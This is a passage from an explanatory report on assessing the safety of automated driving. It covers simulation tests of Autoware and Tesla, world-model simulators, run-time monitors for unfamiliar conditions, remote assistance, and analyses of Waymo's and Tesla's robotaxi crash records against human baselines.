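| Person crosses away from a crosswalk | 78.8% | Fail |

The simulation gave Autoware the exact position of every road user, so these failures came from its decisions, not its perception. A passed skill has a confidence of 95% in the assessment. Like a coverage figure, this confidence depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones.

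In the second part, Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate Autoware's crash rate in continuous simulated traffic. From about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have one crash every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's estimated rate was about a thousand times as high.

Autoware crashed so often that importance sampling was hardly necessary. Ordinary simulation would have reached a 10% error after about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver. The result shows that the assessment can recognise an unsafe system, but not whether it can reliably estimate the crash rate of a safe one. That would be a harder test, because a safe system's few remaining failures may be unusual.

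The continuous traffic revealed faults that fixed scenarios would probably have missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware planned a new path but then stayed stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

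On the real test track, a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software used its own cameras and passed all ten cases it attempted. Five involved a dummy car turning left across its path, and five involved a dummy child crossing the road. These passes are little evidence of a low failure rate, because if the cases were a random sample, each set of five would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

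### World models as simulators

Conventional simulators build scenes from hand-made models of roads, vehicles and people. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to generate what the sensors would record next. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, trained its 2023 model GAIA-1 on about 4,700 hours of driving in London. GAIA-1 converts video into a sequence of codes and predicts the next codes from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts words. It can also use the car's steering and speed as inputs, so the generated view changes with the car's actions. GAIA-2, released in 2025, generates several camera views at once and lets engineers set the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

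Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It is built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a huge and varied collection of video. Waymo's model generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange its road users or change how the car drives. Waymo's demonstrations include simulated scenes of a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road.

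A world model can therefore generate scenes that are missing from a pedestrian detector's recordings. But if the supplier trained the world model on the same snowless recordings, it would have no data on how snow looks through the car's camera. It might generate a street with white ground but give people the strong outlines they have against dry asphalt. The detector could then find every generated pedestrian and still miss the woman in the pale coat. Similarly, if annotators never marked children on sledges as pedestrians, a model that places people according to those labels will not put a child on a sledge when an engineer requests a pedestrian.

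Training on general video, as Waymo does, should reduce this problem, because that video contains plenty of snow and sledges. It helps less with lidar, because ordinary video doesn't record how falling snow scatters a laser beam. It is also a poor guide to how often conditions occur, since people are more likely to film a tornado than drizzle. A world model can therefore be very useful for finding failures while giving a badly wrong value of f(x).

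The supplier can check whether the detector and the world model share gaps by keeping some real recordings out of the training of both. For example, it could withhold recordings of a few hundred pedestrians in snow and have the world model generate similar scenes. If the detector misses 10% of the real pedestrians but only 2% of the generated ones, tests on the generated scenes understate the miss rate by a factor of five.

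### Comparing simulation with the road

More simulation runs reduce only the sampling error. If a car crashes in 1% of simulated hard cut-ins but would crash in 3% of real ones, the estimated rate will be about a third of the real one, even after many more runs. A carmaker therefore has to show how closely the simulator matches reality, and UN rules also require evidence that virtual test environments are credible. According to Liu and colleagues, the two main sources of mismatch are the simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people.

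In the study's own comparison, human drivers in the simulated town had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types also resembled that of Ann Arbor, where Mcity is located.

However, much of this agreement comes from tuning. Simulated drivers crash because they occasionally fail to notice a nearby vehicle. Liu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of such errors over several rounds until the simulated crashes matched real statistics, so a close match shows that the adjustment worked. Tuning the simulator to one city and then predicting the crash rate of another would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues also had no real data to compare with the simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times.

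Even a good match with human drivers is weak evidence about automated cars, which may fail in other situations and may change how people around them behave. On the test track, a real car running Autoware had crashes similar to those in the simulation. But the same simulator generated the traffic around it, and the car again received exact positions instead of using its own sensors. The similar crashes are therefore mainly evidence that the simulator models the car's movements accurately.

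To check simulated sensor data, engineers can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions. They have to compare the results pedestrian by pedestrian, because the detector can have the same miss rate on both versions while missing different people. Suppose it misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in the real recordings and 100 in the simulated copies, but only 20 are missed in both. The simulation has then failed to reproduce 80 of the 100 real misses. Checking that the images look similar is not enough either, since a network can react to details that people don't notice.

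Liu and colleagues propose adding NVIDIA sensor simulators, but their October results include no such comparison. Their 2.3% gap therefore cannot be used for a system that has to detect pedestrians itself.

The comparison also needs real recordings of the simulated conditions, and the carmaker lacks these for rare conditions. Recordings of a few hundred real pedestrians in snow could justify thousands of simulated variations in distance, clothing and light. If nobody has recorded a condition, a simulated failure is still worth investigating, but a simulated pass depends on an untested guess about what the sensors would have recorded.

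## Monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions while driving

A carmaker may not need to train and test for every condition if the car can recognise when it has left the conditions it was validated for and respond safely. A run-time monitor is a program that checks the driving function while the car drives. Its task can be easier than the driving function's, because telling whether a street is white or grey is simpler than finding every person on it.

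The argument depends on how often the monitor is right and on what the car does after an alarm. Let h be the number of situations per kilometre that the driving function would mishandle, c the share of them that the monitor catches in time, and f the number of false alarms per kilometre. If a mishandled situation causes harm with probability H, and the response to an alarm causes harm with probability r, then

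harm per kilometre = h(1 − c)H + hcr + fr

The last term is the harm from needless responses, which a car without a monitor would not cause.

### Three kinds of gap

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe to show what out-of-distribution detection must handle. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn some other sign because of how engineers set up the training.

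A check on ODD limits could catch only the Chinese sign. A comparison with the training data might also catch the rare European one, but would probably miss the sign that was in the training data but that the network did not learn. Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating every unfamiliar situation as unsafe, since a system can handle many of them without trouble.

### Checking the limits of the ODD

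An ODD monitor compares current conditions with the permitted ones. Speed and location are easy to check, but recognising heavy snowfall or worn lane markings requires perception software, which may itself be a learned function. If the monitor misses a departure from the permitted conditions, the car may keep driving normally even though it can no longer perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe stop. Whether it could stop safely after a failure would then depend on luck, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026).

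In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general vision-language models could do this checking. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, from road markings to hail. Given a plain list of conditions, GPT-4o identified 40% of the images correctly. Splitting the list among five "experts", each with step-by-step instructions, raised this to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well. The researchers, some of whom work at Volkswagen, judged this accuracy too low for use in a car but good enough for checking routes in advance. Newer models may well do better, but the images were easy, showing each condition clearly and mostly by day.

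On a second dataset with broader categories, Gemini found 98% of the items, but 29% of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a wrong report can make the car stop for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

### Uncertainty, distance and disagreement

Some monitors use the network's own confidence. A network that classifies objects scores each possible answer, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest score is low. A monitor can also use an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained networks, and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty.

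Neither method catches a confident error. Training rewards high scores for right answers on the training images but does not determine the scores for images unlike them. Several networks trained on the same snowless recordings can also make the same mistake. Koopman considers overconfidence in rare situations a huge and unsolved technical challenge. Missed pedestrians are especially hard to catch, because if the detector draws no box, there may be no score to check.

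Other monitors store the internal values that the network computed for its training images and measure how far a new image's values are from the nearest stored ones. Such a monitor will probably flag a snowy street, but it may also flag a harmless pink van. It may miss the woman in the pale coat. If she barely changes the network's internal values, they will be close to those for an empty pavement.

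Comparing sensors can expose a confident error, for example when the laser scanner reports an obstacle where the camera network finds nothing. The comparison does not reveal objects that both sensors miss, or show which sensor is right when they disagree. A car that brakes for every laser reflection from spray or exhaust will often brake unnecessarily.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how well unfamiliarity predicts when a detector will miss people. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They then used several monitors to reject suspicious images, with thresholds set so that each monitor wrongly rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. With monitors based on three standard unfamiliarity scores, the detector still found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the remaining images.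 The scores were barely better than chance at separating images with a missed person from the rest.

Their own monitor raised the figure to 84.5%. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose network, and was trained on labelled examples of the detector's misses. On images with rain, snow or fog, which were not part of that training, the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. These were not driving images, and a car cannot just reject a difficult view, because it still has to drive through the scene. Even so, the result is a serious problem for any safety argument that uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for failure.

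### False alarms on driving data

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, built a monitor for motion predictors. It compares where the software expected other vehicles to go with where they went. Errors also rise for a while in ordinary busy traffic, so the monitor keeps a running total W and updates it after each block of errors:

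new W = max(0, old W + D − ζ)

D measures how much the latest errors differ from those on familiar data, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. A passing disturbance raises W briefly, while a lasting change pushes it over the alarm threshold. The table shows how often each kind of monitor raised a false alarm when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar cases.

| Recordings | New monitor | Best earlier monitor with a running total | Monitors that judge single moments |
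|---|---|---|---|
| American motorways (NGSIM) | 24% | 36% | 57–62% |
| Boston and Singapore (nuScenes) | 31% | 43% | 65–71% |
| Dense traffic in Beijing (ApolloScape) | 39% | 51% | 73–78% |

The new monitor is clearly better, but it still raises far too many false alarms for a car to stop at each one. The unfamiliar cases were also artificial. Guo and Su shifted recorded paths by about half a metre on average to imitate the effects of snow, sensor faults and similar hazards, which more than doubled the prediction error. The method suits lasting changes but is too slow for a sudden hazard such as a child on a sledge, because it has to wait for vehicles to move and then groups the errors into blocks of 50 time steps. At ten steps a second, a block takes five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres.

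Other monitors look for unknown objects on the road. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes a method that searches for holes in the area a network recognises as road, so it can find an object without first identifying it. A vision-language model then checks each hole and dismisses any that it classifies as something familiar, such as a car, with more than 80% confidence. A confident error at this step could therefore dismiss a real obstacle.

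The method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) had a false-alarm rate, at 95% detection, of 12.9% on the public test set RoadAnomaly and 2.3% on another, Fishyscapes Static. These rates are shares of pixels, so they don't show how often a car would brake unnecessarily. Both test sets are also small, with 60 images in RoadAnomaly and 30 in Fishyscapes Static, where the strange objects were pasted in.

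### CUBICS: one estimate for each situation

A monitor can also act on known weaknesses if someone has measured them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a paper from August 2026, describe a way to estimate a learned component's performance separately for each situation, such as fog at dawn or dusk. For every situation, CUBICS counts successes r and failures s. If it starts with no preference between success and failure, the estimated success rate E and the uncertainty u are

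E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, E is 50% and u is 1. Herd and colleagues applied this to a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K and got the following results for people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
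| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The failure in fog doesn't show in the overall figure, much as the problem with umbrellas didn't show in the pedestrian detector's average. But with only 22 people, the true success rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, even if each person were an independent case. Several of them may have been in the same picture, which would make the estimate less certain still.

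While driving, the car may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If a failure occurs when the estimated probability of fog is 80%, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for fog and 0.2 to other situations. This inflates the estimate for fog if the car often misclassifies clear weather as fog, because easy cases are then counted as fog. CUBICS can also combine the situations into one figure, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, this figure was again 65.3%, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the simple count because it reflects how little data there is for some situations.

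An engineer could use the fog result to restrict the ODD or decide what to record next, and a car could slow down in fog at dawn. Like a scenario catalogue, the method covers only situations that someone has defined, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. Updating its estimates on the road also requires evidence that the detector missed someone. In the experiment, that evidence came from human labels, but a car in service needs another source.

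### Five thousand false alarms for one hazard

Rare hazards make even a good monitor hard to use. Suppose that the car would mishandle one scene in 100,000, and that the monitor catches 95% of these scenes but also raises an alarm in 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 scenes there will be one hazard, which the monitor will probably catch, and about 5,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is correct is

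0.95 / (0.95 + 5,000) ≈ 0.02%

or about one in 5,300. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about one in 100,000.

If two monitors made independent errors, requiring both to agree would cut the false alarms to 250 and still catch 90% of the hazards. In practice, the same harmless but unusual object, such as a pink van, may set off both monitors, so the reduction in false alarms could be smaller.

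Whether the car should act on such weak alarms depends on how likely the response is to injure somebody. If one mishandled scene in ten injures somebody and the response always prevents the injury, the monitor prevents 0.095 injuries per 100,000 scenes. The 5,000 needless responses must cause fewer injuries than that, so a response may injure somebody at most once in about 53,000 times. Easing off the accelerator probably meets this limit, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not.

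### Slowing and stopping

A sensible design therefore matches the response to the strength of the evidence. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance from about 19 metres to 7 at a deceleration of 5 m/s². The lower speed makes a late detection less dangerous, and an impact less severe if the detector never finds a person in the road.

If the system can no longer meet the requirements of its ODD, a fallback has to take over. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes two forms: a human safety driver takes control, or the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, often by braking gently to a stop. Stopping can itself create risk. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a rear-end collision, and robotaxis have got in the way at emergency scenes. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues, which found that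 the timing of the manoeuvre and how the car stops affect safety after a fault. The safest place to stop also depends on the surroundings, which the car may be perceiving badly then.

### Asking a person

Remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive, can address this difficulty. Koopman argues that this is how companies can handle the long tail of rare situations that they can't eliminate through training. Human drivers also meet things they have never seen, but they usually sense that something is wrong, slow down and work out what to do. In Koopman's view, robotaxis are currently viable without remote assistance only within very narrow limits, so remote assistants are essential to safety.

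Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistance to work. The car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, the assistant must have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and human mistakes must be rare enough. Understanding the scene can take tens of seconds or longer, so remote assistance is much better suited to a car stopped at confusing roadworks than to one with a pedestrian two seconds away. A power cut could also cause many cars to request help at once.

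False alarms also take up staff time. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all the cars were driving, each met a new scene every ten seconds, and 5% of scenes sent a false alarm to an agent, the agents would receive 54,000 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, these would keep 450 agents constantly busy. A company with 70 agents would have to filter alarms far more strictly, and a stricter filter misses more hazards.

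Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request remote assistance. US senator Edward Markey asked seven of the companies in early 2026, and all seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. Average one-way connection delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, though some companies gave no figure. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup, but argues that it needs federal oversight.

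The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children and asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs without hitting anyone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

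Markey asks in his report whether a missing American licence or a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the error, and a delay of a fraction of a second should matter little to a stationary car. The car correctly stopped and requested help, but the agent gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that human judgement can fail as a backup even in a situation that every driver should know.

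### What the carmaker must show about the monitor

In a SOTIF argument, a monitor can reduce the risk from Area 3 without anyone having to list the scenarios in it. It also makes ODD restrictions enforceable, and its alarms can help engineers find recordings that belong in the scenario catalogue.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through a safety argument for an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The maker has to show that the truck measures snowfall correctly, recognises when snowfall exceeds the limit, and then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The general template that the paper starts from omits this last step. After release, the maker would track how often the truck fails to recognise heavy snowfall and how often a manoeuvre ends in a safe state.

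Measuring how often the truck fails to detect a named condition, such as snowfall, is feasible. By the zero-failure rule, if the truck detected all of about 60 separate snowfalls, the maker could say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 20. The maker would also need to measure the false-alarm rate in ordinary driving, the time from alarm to response, and the harm that needless responses cause.

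Showing that a monitor catches unlisted hazards is much harder. Hodge and colleagues found little work on verifying out-of-distribution detectors for safety-critical use, and they note that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. A monitor can also catch a far smaller share of the driving function's failures than of unfamiliar scenes, and the share of failures is the relevant figure. A carmaker can estimate it by keeping whole categories, such as sledges, out of the training of both the object detector and the monitor, then counting how many of the object detector's misses the monitor flags. The estimate applies to unlisted hazards only if the monitor reacts to them as it did to the withheld categories.

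## Crash records of deployed fleets

When a carmaker releases a car, it predicts that the car's risk will be acceptable, and crash records can show whether it was right. Checking this prediction is one use of the field monitoring that ISO 21448 requires. Waymo is the only operator of a large fleet that has published enough data for outsiders to attempt this check. It reports on its safety website that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

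### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its own crashes, regardless of fault, with its estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
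| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes after about 170 million miles and a 94% reduction after about 220 million. Both percentages are based on about three crashes, so the figure rose because the cars drove more miles without another confirmed serious crash. However, Waymo relies on police reports to confirm how severe an injury was, and lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so some recent serious crashes may be missing.

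The method comes from papers that Waymo's researchers published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The most recent covers 56.7 million miles, and Waymo (2025) summarizes its results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The size of the safety benefit depends on which crashes are counted. Over the first 22 million miles, Waymo (2024) reported 84% fewer airbag crashes and 73% fewer injury crashes, but only 48% fewer police-reported crashes. This is probably because human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, while a robotaxi company has to report its own to the government.

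### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, handled this reporting gap differently. For most of the period it studied, companies had to report any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of these incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, since ordinary cars don't have them.

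One analysis started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents on private property or during manual driving, and events that weren't crashes left 736 incidents from all companies. In 372 of these, a Waymo car was driving without a human driver. The analysis classified 25 of the 372 as crashes a person would have reported and another 39 as crashes a person might have reported.

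Those 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the rate was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. Counting only the 25 clear cases would give a reduction of 88%, while counting all 372 incidents would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate. But for the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 incidents they left out, which seems very unlikely because many of these were slight contacts with a stationary car.

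### How much the human baseline matters

Both comparisons exclude freeways, because Waymo's cars hardly used them. They differ in how they match locations and correct for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police records for a whole urban area, so their San Francisco baseline includes Oakland. Waymo uses county records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which multiplies the human injury-crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47.

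The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The last two columns are estimates for human drivers.

| Area | Waymo's cars | Waymo's baseline | IIHS baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.36 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.28 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.44 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | – |

The two baselines for San Francisco differ by more than a factor of five. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of 1.47, so most of the gap must come from the choice of roads, vehicles and years. Without that correction, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Comparing all of Waymo's injury crashes in the first four cities with the IIHS baseline would lower it to about 54%. That comparison understates the reduction, because it includes minor injuries that a human driver might not have reported and compares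 city-centre driving with whole urban areas. Waymo does much better than the human baseline in all three estimates, but they vary too much to support a figure as precise as 82%.

The evidence is weaker for cyclists. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 65 crashes that injured a cyclist over the same mileage, while its own vehicles had nine. The IIHS baseline would predict only about 14 crashes involving cyclists, and chance could explain the difference between 14 and nine. The same baseline would predict about 23 crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo had seven that injured a pedestrian, which is still a clear improvement.

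Some other differences matter less than one might expect. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as crashes in which someone was injured. Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

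Human baselines also include drunk and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for estimating how robotaxis change the safety of today's roads, but it sets a low standard for the car. Nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

In the IIHS data, human drivers were in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles on average. Under the zero-failure rule, a fleet would need to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse than human drivers. Waymo has driven twice that distance, but its cars had been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist.

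Showing with 95% confidence that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers takes 285 million miles if the test allows two fatal crashes. Waymo had driven slightly less than that by June. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance, while Waymo probably had two, or three if its remaining serious crash was also fatal. The record therefore favours Waymo but falls just short of 95% confidence. The rule also requires the length of the test to be fixed in advance, which nobody did. In August, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo vehicle, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Allowing a third fatal crash would lengthen the test to 352 million miles.

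The two earlier crashes led to a public dispute over whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, cites a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo looks worse. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the Waymo figure counts cars in fatal crashes, while the human figure counts deaths. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two cars in a fatal crash. Counted by car, human drivers average one fatal crash per 56 million miles nationwide. Koopman instead divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gave Waymo 0.47 deaths at the time. The reply's arithmetic is right, but two crashes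 are too few to show whether Waymo or human drivers are safer.

The Argument concludes that the injury and airbag data are enough to call Waymo safer. That is true for injuries, but the data may not support the same conclusion about deaths. About one in ten serious crashes in the human baselines is fatal, while at least two of Waymo's three serious crashes probably were. Other drivers apparently caused both of those, so the difference doesn't show that Waymo's crashes are deadlier, but it is a reason not to apply the 95% reduction to deaths. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, told Zipper that Waymo had not yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

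The mileage of deployed fleets is growing quickly. When Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. Waymo has since driven about the distance required, but with at least one fatal crash.

### Tesla's first months in Austin

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* reports that the first nine happened over roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. It puts the human rate at one crash every 200,000 miles,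 after allowing for unreported crashes.

Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. But this is a loose count that includes contacts few people would report, and by the same count Waymo had one crash every 98,000 miles, which would be about twice the rate of human drivers. One of Tesla's crashes was with a bus while the robotaxi was standing still. With only 14 crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, so even the difference from Waymo could be due to chance.

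Nobody can repeat the IIHS analysis for Tesla, because the company removes the descriptions from its crash reports. The mileage is an estimate by the news site Electrek, and the employees on board may have prevented other crashes. Tesla first reported a July crash as property damage only, then changed the report in December to show that someone had been injured and taken to hospital. The early record is unfavourable, but the data are too poor to support a precise crash rate.

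Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports that Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. A crash rate cannot be calculated from this count without the mileage. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, says that the company's robotaxi crashes have recently grown faster than its mileage.

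### Does a good record carry over to new conditions?

Waymo's website doesn't give the crash rates the company predicted before each launch, but its results elsewhere can serve as a rough prediction. At the rate of the other four areas, Waymo's cars would have had about six injury crashes in Atlanta. They had seven, while human drivers would be expected to have had 56. This is good evidence that a system can move to a new city without becoming much less safe.

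In Los Angeles, the same calculation predicts 41 injury crashes, but there were about 58. Although the rate there was still 65% below Waymo's human baseline, chance alone is unlikely to explain so many extra crashes. A carmaker following ISO 21448 should investigate whether the crashes share a triggering condition.

Early results from a city can be misleading. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The data were compatible with anything from an 87% lower rate to one almost four times as high. After 21 million miles, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. Across all four cities, the rate of crashes that people would report fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but this could be due to chance.

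These records don't help a carmaker whose pedestrian detector was trained without snow data. Waymo says that its five areas have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human baseline covers driving in snow. If the human rate of serious crashes were the same in snow as elsewhere, 0.21 per million miles, the zero-failure rule would require a fleet to drive about 14 million miles in snow without a serious crash to show that its rate was no higher. If it snowed during 5% of the fleet's driving, that would take about 286 million miles in total, which is more than Waymo's entire record.

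Waymo says that it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Henry Liu, who leads the Mcity test centre, told Zipper that most of Waymo's driving had been on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's good safety record therefore comes mainly from slower roads, where a late reaction is less likely to be fatal.

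Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a San Francisco freeway it was not cleared to use. The car stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police data treat human drivers the same way, but the rule may favour robotaxis if they stop in awkward places more often than people do.

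Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of these rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so overcautious braking explains at most some of them. Most of the mistakes that Waymo's cars may have made involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Rear-end crashes are also where Waymo has one of its smallest advantages, with 48% fewer injuries than expected.

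### Software updates and remote staff

Software updates limit what a fleet's crash record can predict, as they do for test drives. Koopman told Zipper that companies should therefore "reset the odometer" after major updates.

Suppose the mileage count restarts with each new version. At 4 million miles a week, a rate Waymo had passed by early 2026, the new version would need three and a half weeks without a serious crash to satisfy the zero-failure rule, or about eight months without a fatal one. Restarting the count is therefore feasible for serious injuries, but not for deaths unless major updates are rare.

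Waymo replies that splitting its mileage by version would reduce the statistical power of the comparison, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Victor adds that every major update goes through testing and a readiness review before release. The combined record is good evidence that this process has worked so far, but a bad version could easily go unnoticed in it. Software twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about two serious crashes in a week, which would lower the overall reduction only from 95% to about 92%.

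Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argues that crash rates mean little without information on how much remote staff help the cars. Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of the system, and that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD found its programme in line with industry best practice. The published rates measure the combined safety of the cars and the remote staff, which is what matters to other road users. But those rates may not hold if the fleet grows faster than the staff, or in an event like the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections.

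Liu also told Zipper that no unbiased, transparent analysis of the industry's safety existed and that outsiders lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this, pointing to the crash and location files on its website. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly answers the objection because its researchers judged the crashes themselves, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current reporting system could not monitor a large-scale expansion.

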